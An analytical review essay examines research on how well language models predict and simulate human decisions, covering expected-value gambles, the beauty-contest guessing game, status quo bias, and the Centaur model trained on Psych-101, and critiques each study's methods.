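The models did the tasks both with and without a chain of thought. In the table, the first number in each cell is the correlation between a model's answers and the option with the highest expected value. The second is the correlation between the model's answers and what people chose.

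| Task | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4-Turbo, with reasoning | GPT-4-Turbo, answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict one person | 0.94 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.60 |
| Predict percentages | 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.62 | 0.34 / 0.48 |
| Choose a machine | 0.93 / 0.61 | 0.91 / 0.62 | 0.42 / 0.58 |

When GPT-4o reasoned about one person, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value. Because it gave a single answer to each problem, this means it predicted the option with the higher expected value about 97% of the time. People's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48. That figure seems to count each problem by what most people chose, in which case the majority took the higher-value option in about 74% of problems.

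People's random errors can't explain this gap. A model that always gives the most probable answer won't reproduce scattered mistakes, but most people chose the lower-value option in about a quarter of the problems, so a perfect predictor of this kind would have named it in those problems. GPT-4o named it in about 3%. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, since chance can decide the majority when people split almost evenly.

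The gap between 0.61 and 0.48 doesn't show that GPT-4o predicted people's choices better than expected value does, because the 0.61 compares GPT-4o's answers with the percentage of people who chose each option, not with the majority's choice. Always choosing the option with the higher expected value would probably have scored about as well, since that differs from GPT-4o's answers on only 3% of problems.

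More capable models were generally closer to expected value. With reasoning, the correlation with expected value rose from 0.57 for Llama-3-8B to 0.76 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.80 for Llama-3-70B, and over 0.9 for the two GPT-4 models. The correlation with people's choices rose much less, from 0.46 for Llama-3-8B to between 0.58 and 0.64 for the others.

### Answering at once, and predicting monkeys

Without a chain of thought, GPT-4-Turbo predicted people nearly as well, but its answers were much further from expected value. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to its predictions. Expected value fitted badly. Theories in which people don't value money in proportion to its amount fitted better, so the model seems to have allowed for this. Prospect theory barely improved the fit further, because the fitted probability weights, unlike people's, were close to the true probabilities.

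The best fit was a mixture of two ways of weighting probabilities. One was accurate, and the other, which applied in a minority of cases, weighted them all equally, so a 5% chance of $12 counted as much as a 50% chance. Written reasoning apparently stopped the models from ignoring probabilities, but it also led them to predict that people would calculate correctly with probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also varied the description of who was choosing. When GPT-4o reasoned before predicting, its predictions correlated with expected value at 0.96 or 0.97 for a man or woman of a particular age, and at 0.87 for a monkey. Only when the model reasoned first did its predictions for the monkey match people's real choices better than its predictions for people did, at 0.63 compared with 0.53 to 0.55.

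So GPT-4o could predict less orderly choices when the description suggested them, but it didn't for an ordinary person. The result isn't evidence about real monkeys, because the experiment included no data on what monkeys choose.

### Is it rational to maximise expected value?

Expected value is a questionable standard of rationality. Someone who needs exactly $5 for the train is right to take a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $12. More generally, an extra dollar may matter less to a person the more she has, which gives her a good reason to accept a lower average payoff for less risk.

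The prompts also favoured expected value by telling each model that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". The models may have predicted rational choices partly because they took this stated goal literally. The participants may have cared about other things, such as avoiding disappointment or finishing quickly.

Another problem is that the payment rule could reward participants for choosing the option with the lower expected value. According to the prompts, a participant received 10% of the reward as a bonus, and nothing if the reward was negative. Suppose one machine pays $5 for certain, and the other has an even chance of paying $16 or losing $10. The first has an expected value of $5 and the second only $3. But the first earns a bonus of 50 cents, while the second earns 80 cents on average, because the participant doesn't bear the loss. If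 this rule applied to the real participants, some of their choices that didn't maximize expected value were sensible ways to make money. GPT-4o had the same information and still almost always named the option with the higher expected value.

These objections apply more to the word "rational" in the paper's title than to its main result. The models predicted that people would maximise expected value, and people often didn't, whether or not they ought to have.

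Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, applied many other standards of rationality. They tested models on logic problems, sunk costs, framing effects and economic games, and gave them questionnaires about habits such as self-reflection. The models scored as highly rational overall, and larger models scored higher. The models' own choices therefore seem rational by more than one standard, although a model that describes itself as reflective may not be. Because the models answered as participants, the results don't show how rational they expect people to be.

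### Working backwards from choices to preferences

Liu and colleagues' other experiment tested inverse modelling. It used 47 choices from a 2017 study by Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, in which people saw what someone had chosen and judged how much that person liked a particular item. If someone takes a bag containing only a black candy and leaves a bag containing four candies of other colours, that is good evidence that she likes black candies. If she takes a bag of four candies, one of them black, because it is the only bag on offer, we learn almost nothing about whether she likes them.

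Jern and colleagues' participants ranked all 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked the item. GPT-4-Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47, so Liu and colleagues had the models compare all 1,081 pairs of choices. They then ranked the choices by how often the models picked each one.

Two calculations use Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences from her choices, assuming she is noisily rational. One estimates how much she values an item, and the other gives the probability that it is her favourite. People's rankings correlated with each calculation at 0.98. With reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the calculations at 0.95 and 0.94 respectively, and with people's rankings at 0.97.

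The task was harder when electric shocks replaced the candies. GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87, and its correlations with the two calculations fell to 0.68 and 0.74. Since its rankings were closer to people's than to either calculation, Liu and colleagues suggest that it may use some of the same shortcuts as people. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning, its correlation with people was only 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks.

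Liu and colleagues conclude that models have one consistent picture of human choice, in which people are more rational than they really are. But a model with a much more accurate picture would probably give the same answers about candies. The candy choices don't involve probabilities, so someone who gives certainty too much weight would choose the same bags as someone who doesn't. A model can therefore match people's judgements in the candy task by assuming only that people usually take the bag they like more, which is true, and still mispredict their gambles, which depend on how they treat risk.

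### People overestimate each other too

A model can also match human judgement without matching human behaviour, because people misjudge one another. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who asked people to predict other people's choices between gambles. Whether people avoided risk or sought it, they predicted that others would do so less, so their predictions were closer to expected value than their own choices were.

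This may explain why simulated people can seem realistic when they aren't. If we judge a simulated shopper by whether she does what we expect, we may approve of one who is more sensible than real shoppers. However, Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices in the study's own gambles, so we don't know whether GPT-4o overestimates people's rationality more than people do.

The human error isn't egocentric, because someone who avoids risk and attributes her own reaction to others would expect them to avoid it just as much. Simulation could still produce the error if she imagines the gamble without feeling much of the fear of losing. The observers in the lottery-ticket experiment may have made the same mistake by imagining the ticket without feeling attached to it. The error could be explained equally well if people predict choices using a theory that leaves out most feelings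 about risk.

Liu and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the models' error. Writers and editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication, so the training text may make people look more logical than they are. Raters may also prefer answers that fit their expectations of people, in which case post-training would reward the error. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version could help separate these explanations.

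### Simulation, or one theory used twice?

GPT-4o's own choices agreed with expected value in 96% of problems, and its predictions of people's choices did so in 97%. We would expect this similarity if GPT-4o predicted people by simulation, making the choice itself. Its own choices show little bias, so this method would miss other people's biases. GPT-4o has almost certainly read about prospect theory, so it should have predicted these biases if it had relied on theory instead, but it missed them.

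But a single theory of choice could produce both results. A model that has learned to multiply each prize by its probability can do this both when asked to choose and when asked to predict the choice of someone who wants money. The prompts encouraged this by stating the same goal in both tasks. The model may have learned a more accurate theory of how people gamble but not applied it, because the question seemed to be about making money.

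The problems in which GPT-4o departed from expected value would be more informative. Its scores imply about 370 such problems when it was choosing and about 270 when it was predicting one person. If the two sets were unrelated, only about ten problems would be in both. A much larger overlap would suggest that choosing and predicting share a common process, though researchers would have to exclude problems with difficult arithmetic, which could cause errors in both tasks.

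The monkey result is hard to explain by simulation alone. A model that attributed its own choice to everyone would have made the same predictions for monkeys as for people. GPT-4o must have used something it had learned about monkeys, either to adjust a simulation or in place of one.

### Guessing what other people will guess

The models Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024. Newer models often reason for longer, which could help them calculate expected value more reliably or give them more chance to recall how people really gamble. Researchers have tested some newer models on a different problem, a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins.

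Economists call this a beauty contest. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) traces the name to a passage by John Maynard Keynes about newspaper competitions in which readers picked the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to everyone's average preferences, so to play well, a reader had to predict the others' choices.

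In the number game, we can describe players by how many steps ahead they think:

| Level | What the player assumes | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, so guesses at random | 50 on average |
| 1 | The others are at level 0 | 33 |
| 2 | The others are at level 1 | 22 |
| 3 | The others are at level 2 | 15 |
| No limit | Everyone reasons perfectly and knows that everyone else does | 0 |

If everybody guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing their guess, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. But 0 is usually a bad guess against real people. A good player predicts how far the others will reason, then goes one step further. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which groups of 18 students guessed 29 on average, making the winning number about 19. Groups of professionals guessed 19 on average, making the winning number about 13.

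Alekseenko and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o, play 16 versions of the guessing game, 50 times each. The versions came from earlier experiments with people and differed in their rules, number of players and type of opponent, such as first-year students, game theorists or angry people. The models generally guessed lower when their opponents were more sophisticated, as people do. All except a small Llama model also tended to guess lower than the human players had.

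Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. That may be right, but the models aren't necessarily overestimating their opponents. If people guess 29 on average, a player who predicts this perfectly will guess 19. To test for overestimation, we have to compare a model's guess with the winning number. The prompt told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model could take this as an instruction to play like a typical student, or as information about how students will play.

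When only two players try to guess two thirds of their average, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose and neither player needs to predict the other's guess. Only 10% of students and 37% of professionals at conferences on decision-making chose 0, and the models failed to choose it too. In one reply, GPT-4o mini used the usual reasoning for larger groups. It reasoned that its opponent might guess around 50, calculated that two thirds of this was 33, and guessed 25.

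*BehaviorBench* (2026) tests models' strategic decisions using records of people playing the game. Researchers can use these records to check whether a model's guess would have won, which is a better test than how close the guess was to 0.

### What models assume about AI opponents

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the game to 28 models and told them that they were playing against humans, against other AI models, or against "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times under each description. These are the median guesses of six of them:

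| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-one of the 28 models clearly guessed lower against AI models than against humans, and 12 of these usually guessed 0 against AI models. Against humans, the 21 models typically guessed about 20, which is close to the winning number in the groups of students. So in this game, newer models don't seem to expect people to be more rational than they are.

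The contrast with the gambles may come from the models' training data. Experiments with this game are famous, and accounts of them tend to stress that choosing 0 loses. A model can reproduce that fact without working out how people reason. The prompts also differed. Kim asked for a guess that would beat humans, while Liu and colleagues described people who wanted to make as much money as possible. A less familiar game would better test whether models can predict limited reasoning in general. Alekseenko and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues on one such game, in which players request sums of money. Language models were *less* sophisticated than people in that game.

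The models may well overestimate each other's rationality. Averaging Kim's results for all 28 models gives a mean guess of about 8.6 against other AI models, so if these models had played each other, the winning number would have been near 6. A guess of 6 would have beaten the models that guessed 0.

Kim interprets the results as self-awareness, and argues that the models rank themselves above other AI models and other AI models above humans. The difference between humans and AI models is large, but it may only reflect a common belief about computers that people also hold. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants playing for money guessed significantly lower against language models than against humans, mainly because more of them guessed 0.

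The evidence that models rank themselves highest is weaker. Describing opponents as "like you" lowered the average guess in 20 of the 21 models, but usually only slightly. The phrase also implies that the opponents will reason as the model does, which is a reason to guess lower even if the model doesn't rank itself above other models. Kim tested only one prompt for each kind of opponent and acknowledges that the results may depend on the wording.

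Models may also lack a consistent view of humans and machines. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. On a scale from 1 to 100, every model trusted the experts more on average, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet on one of the two. The models bet on the algorithm more often, even though each was the better predictor in half of the trials. The models' stated trust predicted their bets poorly, and a model's guess in Kim's game might be just as poor at predicting what it would assume about people elsewhere. The eight models date from 2024, as do those Liu and colleagues tested.

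### A game without a textbook answer

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on a game in which the best play depends entirely on the opponents. Two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the game. An even split loses to a candidate who gives up a few states to win the rest, and any other fixed plan also loses to some alternative.

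More than 200 people entered strategies in a tournament where every strategy played every other. In a later tournament, the researchers added an equal number of strategies from language models, and people still took all of the top ten places. A more varied group is more likely to take the top places, but Dagaev and colleagues report that people also did better overall. They describe the models' strategies as simpler and more stereotyped.

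This suggests that the models guess well in the beauty contest partly because the game is famous. It doesn't show that they overestimated people's rationality, since they may have underestimated it or made no serious attempt to predict people's choices.

The human players hardly changed their strategies when language models joined the tournament, but in the beauty contest people guessed lower numbers against language models. The beauty contest has an obvious "rational" answer, which may be the only reason people there acted on the belief that machines are rational.

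### People who are too nice

Language models can also idealise people in ways that have little to do with rational choice. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025), eight models each played all the participants in simulated group chats. The researchers compared these chats with two collections of conversations between people.

The simulated people were more positive, repeated one another more and disagreed less. They used more words about thinking, such as "know" and "because", and fewer about feelings and other people. They also stuck to whatever topic came up first. In tests with one small Llama model, groups of more than five became steadily more cheerful as they grew.

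The characters that the models made up for the chats also had an unrepresentative mix of jobs. Between 27% and 62% were professionals, compared with about 10% of workers worldwide. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations make up about 40% of the world's workforce, but no more than 6.4% of the characters. Bian and colleagues counted mentions of occupations in a large collection of books and found a similar skew, with 52% referring to professionals and under 2% to farm workers and elementary occupations.

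The cheerfulness may instead come from post-training. Bian and colleagues found that the preferred answers in two collections of human preferences were more positive than the rejected ones. They didn't train models with and without such preferences to see what changed, so the evidence is only correlational. The comparison conversations also came from pairs of paid workers, who may argue less than friends or colleagues would.

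These results don't confirm those of Liu and colleagues, because a cheerful character isn't necessarily a rational one. The effect of reasoning also seems to differ. Step-by-step reasoning moved predictions about gambles towards expected value, while the two models trained to reason, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less persistently positive than the others. On one of the two collections, o3's tone was statistically indistinguishable from people's. More reasoning might therefore make a simulated person's conversation more natural but her choices less so.

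## Can language models be made to predict biased choices?

By default, GPT-4o predicted that people would gamble more rationally than they do. Researchers have tried to change models' predictions with different prompts and further training. Their results are easy to misread because an experiment may not separate three abilities: showing a bias in the model's own answers, describing the bias, and predicting when a particular person will show it.

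Status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one already has, illustrates the difference between showing, describing and predicting a bias. A model shows the bias if it favours a job more because the prompt says it already holds that job. It can describe the bias if it can explain what psychologists have found. To predict the bias, it must work out which people will stay in a job they would otherwise have turned down, and which will leave. Under the shared-bias condition, a model that has the bias could predict it by simulation without being able to describe it. A model that can only describe the bias has to apply that knowledge to people's choices, which GPT-4o apparently failed to do with prospect theory.

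### Simulated people who knew too much

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried to reproduce four well-known experiments with OpenAI's models of the time. Each prompt described a named participant, such as Ms. Huang, partway through an experiment, and the model completed the description. Changing the name from prompt to prompt produced a sample of simulated participants.

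One experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. People usually reject very low offers, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. The largest model tested on this game reproduced this pattern. Its simulated players almost always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $1 or less, while the smallest model's simulated players accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer.

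In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks until the end of the series. In the simulation, 75 of 100 simulated participants did. The largest model also reproduced people's difficulty with "garden-path" sentences, such as "The old man the boat", which are grammatical but look wrong at first. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of these experiments, so Aher and colleagues also wrote new sentences and a new obedience scenario.

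The fourth experiment asked for numbers that most people have to guess, such as the melting point of aluminium. Real guesses vary widely, but with the three newest models, including GPT-4, at least half of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to each question. Aher and colleagues call this "hyper-accuracy distortion". In another of their examples, GPT-4 wrote a story in which a five-year-old called Alice works out that driving 238,900 miles to the moon at 60 miles an hour would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

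This looks like the curse of knowledge, with the model attributing its own knowledge to everyone. Aher and colleagues sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, so the lack of variety didn't come from always choosing the most probable answer. They suspect that post-training is the cause, because the older models didn't have the problem. Training a model to give true answers might make it less likely to write a false number for anybody, even if it correctly represents what that person knows. Researchers could check by asking the model how far off a typical person's guess would be. If it answered this well but still gave every simulated participant the right answer, it would be able to describe people's ignorance without using it to predict their answers.

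### Reproducing status quo bias

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) compared newer models with 1,100 people who had made the same decisions. Each person chatted with a bot about a topic such as their taste in music, then faced one of three choices: how to divide a road safety budget, which company to invest in, or which of two teaching jobs to take. Each choice had one version with no status quo and two more in which one option or the other was the status quo. Some participants first had to do arithmetic and remember details, but this made no significant difference to their bias.

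The results below are for people who had the simpler chat. The effect size is Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

It is 0 when the proportions are equal and about 3.14 when one is 100% and the other is 0%. The last column shows the result of the formula for the second and fourth columns.

| Option | Chosen when it was the status quo | Chosen when neither was | Chosen when the other was | Reported h | h for the status quo effect |
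|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the budget for car safety | 51% | 23% | 14% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Investing in the medium-risk company | 74% | 73% | 22% | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Job at College A | 70% | 55% | 53% | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Pilli and Nallur report no status quo bias in the investment decision, but their figures show a very large one. Their effect sizes match a comparison between how often people kept one option and how often they kept the other. For investments, these rates were 74% and 78%, which gives an effect size (Cohen's h) of only 0.09. This effect size would be zero even if everyone kept the option they already had, because both rates would be 100%.

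They then built a simulated counterpart, or *agent*, for each participant by giving a model the person's demographic details and their chat up to the decision. There were three prompts. The first just described the model as a participant in a study, the second asked it to answer as naturally as a human would in everyday life, and the third told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases". These are the reported effect sizes for GPT-4.1 after the simpler chat:

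| Decision | People | "Participant" prompt | "Natural" prompt | "Susceptible" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| Job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

Pilli and Nallur conclude that models reproduce human biases "with precision", because under the first two prompts GPT-4.1 showed a significant effect in exactly the cases where they had found one in people. This comparison leaves out the size of the effect, so an h of 2.78 in the model counts as a match for 0.46 in people. It is also unclear what 2.78 means. If they calculated it as they did for people, the agents almost always chose the same college whichever job they held, which would not be status quo bias. If they calculated it in the usual way, the agents almost never changed jobs. Neither result resembles the behavior of people, whose preference for College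 A rose from 53% to 70% when they already worked there.

The results may be so extreme partly because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time, which exaggerates any common tendency. GPT-5, a newer model, did worse than GPT-4.1 by the same test with the first two prompts. The "susceptible" prompt produced very large effects in all three decisions, as one would expect if GPT-4.1 can describe status quo bias and act it out on request but can't estimate how strong it usually is.

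### Do studies of bias make models more biased?

A model that can describe a bias might also acquire it. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) argues that models mistake behaviour for preference, and that published studies of human biases can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" by making models more biased. The paper reports four studies with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B.

The first two studies used two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which the prompt described as equal in value. In Study 1, the models learned that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests a liking for Tenits. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They chose the sure payment more often when it was in the currency people liked. This preference affected the choice in 37.5% of runs when following it did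 not reduce the expected payoff, and in 17% when following it halved the expected payoff.

In Study 2, the models learned that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This isn't evidence that they like Tenits, since 12 is more than 11, but the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In every reply that Yechiam and Tarabeih reviewed, GPT-4o had inferred that people preferred the currency they chose.

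That inference may be more reasonable than it seems. The prompt first stated that people "tend to treat them differently" and then gave the choices as examples. A person reading this would probably also conclude that people prefer Tenits, because otherwise the examples would be pointless. The preferred currency also came first in every example and in the lottery, so the models may have favoured whichever name came first. Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't give the same prompt to people. Removing the opening statement and varying the order would test their interpretation better.

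Study 3 was about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. The models read about an invented experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses, each of which would win them $6 or lose them a set amount between $2 and $7. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured loss aversion with λ, which equals 1 when losses and gains count equally. For example, someone who accepts a possible loss of $4 but not $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, which was scored as 1.35.

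Qwen's own choices gave a λ of 1.74 when the people in the experiment were loss averse and about 0.94 when they were gain-seeking. GPT-4o's λ changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. Changing the number of participants from 10,583 to 43 made almost no difference. This is better evidence of copying without weighing the evidence, because a reader who used the experiment to learn about people in general should trust the larger sample more.

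In Study 4, the models read one of three real reviews of research on loss aversion, or none, and then made choices about similar coin tosses. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract of a review that put people's λ at 1.96, and 1.04 after it read the abstract of a review, co-written by Yechiam, that found hardly any loss aversion. Qwen's values were 1.17 and 1.05. The full papers had a similar effect on GPT-4o.

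But the prompt told the models to answer using "*only*" the information provided. A model given the finding that people weigh losses almost twice as heavily as gains may have made loss-averse choices simply because it was following that instruction. Putting a paper in the prompt also differs from training a model on it. GPT-4o was very probably trained on many papers about loss aversion, one of the most widely discussed biases, yet its λ was only 1.09 when the prompt included no paper. So the result gives little support to the claim that publishing studies of a bias makes models more biased. A direct test would train copies of one model on papers reporting either strong or weak loss aversion, then compare their choices with no paper in the prompt.

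Even so, the experiments show that describing other people to a model can change the answers it gives for itself. This is the reverse of an egocentric error. A model that shares a bias with people may have acquired it from what it learned about them.

### Training on ten million choices

Researchers can also train a model on people's actual choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected records of 160 psychological experiments and rewrote them as text. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, including choices on the gambles for which GPT-4o predicted more rational behavior than people showed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this collection and called the resulting model Centaur.

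In each record, a participant reads the instructions and then makes a series of choices. During training, the researchers scored the model only on its predictions of those choices, so it did not learn to predict the wording of the instructions. They left Llama's existing connections unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

They then tested Centaur on participants and experiments it hadn't seen. They report the average negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or about 64%. The table converts their scores to probabilities this way. The specialised models are theories of particular tasks, such as prospect theory for gambles.

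| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three options, after training on two or more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that Binz and colleagues compared. It kept its advantage when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in one experiment's story, which shows that it had learned more than the original wording. The logical reasoning test was more demanding because Binz and colleagues had kept such experiments out of the training data.

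Some of the improvement may come from learning how random people's choices are. A model that overestimated how consistent people are would make better predictions in a new experiment once it learned to allow for more randomness, even if it had learned nothing about the biases involved. To show that Centaur had learned about a new bias, researchers would have to check whether it predicts the direction of people's mistakes, not just whether its probabilities are more accurate overall.

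### Does Centaur reproduce people's thinking?

Most of the criticism accepts that Centaur predicts well. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that a participant may have to remember letters in one experiment and choose a slot machine in another, but Centaur's task is always to finish a story about another agent. So its success across many experiments doesn't make it a general theory of how people do these tasks. In the terms used earlier, Centaur predicts participants, but these tests don't show that it simulates them.

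*Not Even Wrong* (2025) praises Psych-101 but argues more generally that prediction has limits as an explanation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that hidden regularities in the training data may explain part of Centaur's success. For instance, if people tend to repeat their last choice in a task, a model could learn to predict this without using the task's instructions.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) argue that Centaur is fundamentally limited in how well it understands instructions. One way to check this is to reverse an instruction, so that it tells participants to lose points instead of winning them, and leave the rest of the record unchanged. People would choose differently, so a model that kept making the same predictions would be relying on the pattern of choices in the record rather than the instruction.

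Science (2025) reported that critics also objected to Centaur's ability to recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. The simulated participants who all knew the melting point of aluminium had a similar problem. A language model can look back at the digits in its prompt, so it has to learn to fail where a person would. Training on human data apparently didn't teach Centaur to do this reliably.

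Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about later research that casts doubt on their study, and had received no answer when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* But their original paper addresses part of the criticism, because it presents Centaur as a step towards a theory of human thinking rather than the theory itself.

They illustrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people picked the product with more good ratings and used the best expert to break ties. This rule fitted people's choices less well than Centaur did. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't, and found that people sometimes followed the best expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two considerations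 fitted as well as Centaur, and a person can understand it. A model that doesn't think like people can therefore still help researchers find out how people think. However, the good fit doesn't establish whether the weighted average describes the process in people's heads.

### Giving the model an equation

If researchers have a formula for a bias, they can ask a model to follow it. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A prosecutor presents evidence in three rounds, and a language model playing the court updates its belief that the defendant is guilty and decides whether to convict.

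Their formulas describe different ways of responding to evidence. One of them, Grether's α–β model, adds two exponents to Bayes' rule. With only two possibilities, guilty and innocent, it becomes:

new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the defendant were guilty. With α and β both at 1, this is Bayes' rule. Another formula, conservative updating, moves only part of the way from the old belief to the one that Bayes' rule gives. Suppose that the court starts with a 20% belief in guilt and hears evidence that is three times likelier if the defendant is guilty:

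| How the court updates | New belief in guilt |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 43% |
| Conservative, going half of the way | 31% |
| Neglects its old belief (α = ½) | 60% |
| Overreacts to the evidence (β = 2) | 69% |

When told how to update their beliefs, large models followed the instructions reasonably well, but small ones often didn't. With the most incriminating evidence first, GPT-5 told to follow Bayes' rule convicted in 87% of cases after one round, compared with 26% when told to stay close to a fixed reference belief. The models also showed a bias that wasn't in their instructions. The order of the evidence affected their verdicts even when they were told to follow Bayes' rule, which gives the same final answer in any order.

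Cheng and colleagues then trained three small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding beliefs close to the ones the formulas gave. The average error fell by 26.5% on new parameter values. When a narrower version of the training left out some formulas, the models improved less consistently on those.

These tests measure how well a model follows a formula, not how well it predicts people. One comparison did use real verdicts, from 446 court sessions. Cheng and colleagues fitted α and β to each session's verdicts and put the values in the prompt. For the stronger models, this matched about 5% to 9% more of the real verdicts than asking the model to play a judge. But the fitted values reflect how readily that court convicted, and the other prompt lacked that information. If the researchers scored the prompts on the same verdicts they had used for fitting, some of the improvement would be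 guaranteed. A fairer test would fit the values to half of a session's verdicts and predict the rest.

They also trained small models to play the prosecutor. Models that had practised on courts with various biases changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those that had practised only on courts that followed Bayes' rule, even when the court was GPT-5-mini. This shows that variety is useful in training against other models, but they didn't test the prosecutors on people.

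For some purposes, a simulated bias doesn't have to match a real person's. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, use simulated decision-makers to measure whether the wording of medical advice could mislead someone. They say they aren't trying to reproduce human decisions, and they ran a separate experiment with medically trained participants. In that experiment, reading a model's analysis led participants to change a correct answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases on average.

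### Averages and individuals

A model that reproduces how often people make a mistake may still fail to predict who will make it. Pilli and Nallur also scored their agents on this. GPT-4.1 did best, with a precision of 68.5%, which they describe as significantly better than chance. But in their data, always guessing what most people chose in the same version of the decision would have been right about 70% of the time. If their measure is close to the share of correct guesses, the agents did no better than this baseline.

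The researchers also replaced each participant's side of the chat with random text, and the score dropped only slightly, so the agents can't have relied much on what the person had said. The chat topics may partly explain this, since someone's opinion of pop music is little help in predicting how they will divide a road safety budget. Pilli and Nallur conclude that the model could predict what people tend to do but not "what this human is likely to do".

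A language model can simulate people who differ from one another in consistent ways without matching how real people behave. In Aher and colleagues' ultimatum game, pairs of names that made a simulated player more likely to accept $2 also made the player more likely to accept $3. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted one from a man about 20% of the time. Some experiments with people have found gender differences in this game, but the findings are inconsistent. The model may have been applying a stereotype.

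Centaur has better information about individuals, because it is given each person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Those choices are most of its information about the person, since Psych-101 contains little about participants' ages, personalities or circumstances. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices for a learning task, some simulated participants repeated choices that had been rewarded, some planned using their knowledge of how the task worked, and others combined the two. Real participants vary in the same way, so Centaur wasn't just simulating an average person. To see how much it learns about each individual, researchers could adapt Pilli and Nallur's test by swapping one participant's earlier choices for another's. If Centaur's predictions got much worse, it must have been using information specific to that person.

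Tutoring software needs this sort of prediction. Aher and colleagues warn that a science tutor would be less effective if it assumed that every student knew aluminium's melting point. Students with misconceptions make regular mistakes, so adding random ones wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. She will answer 26 to 52 − 38 (the right answer is 14), but she will get 47 − 25 right. A good simulation of her has to reproduce both answers.

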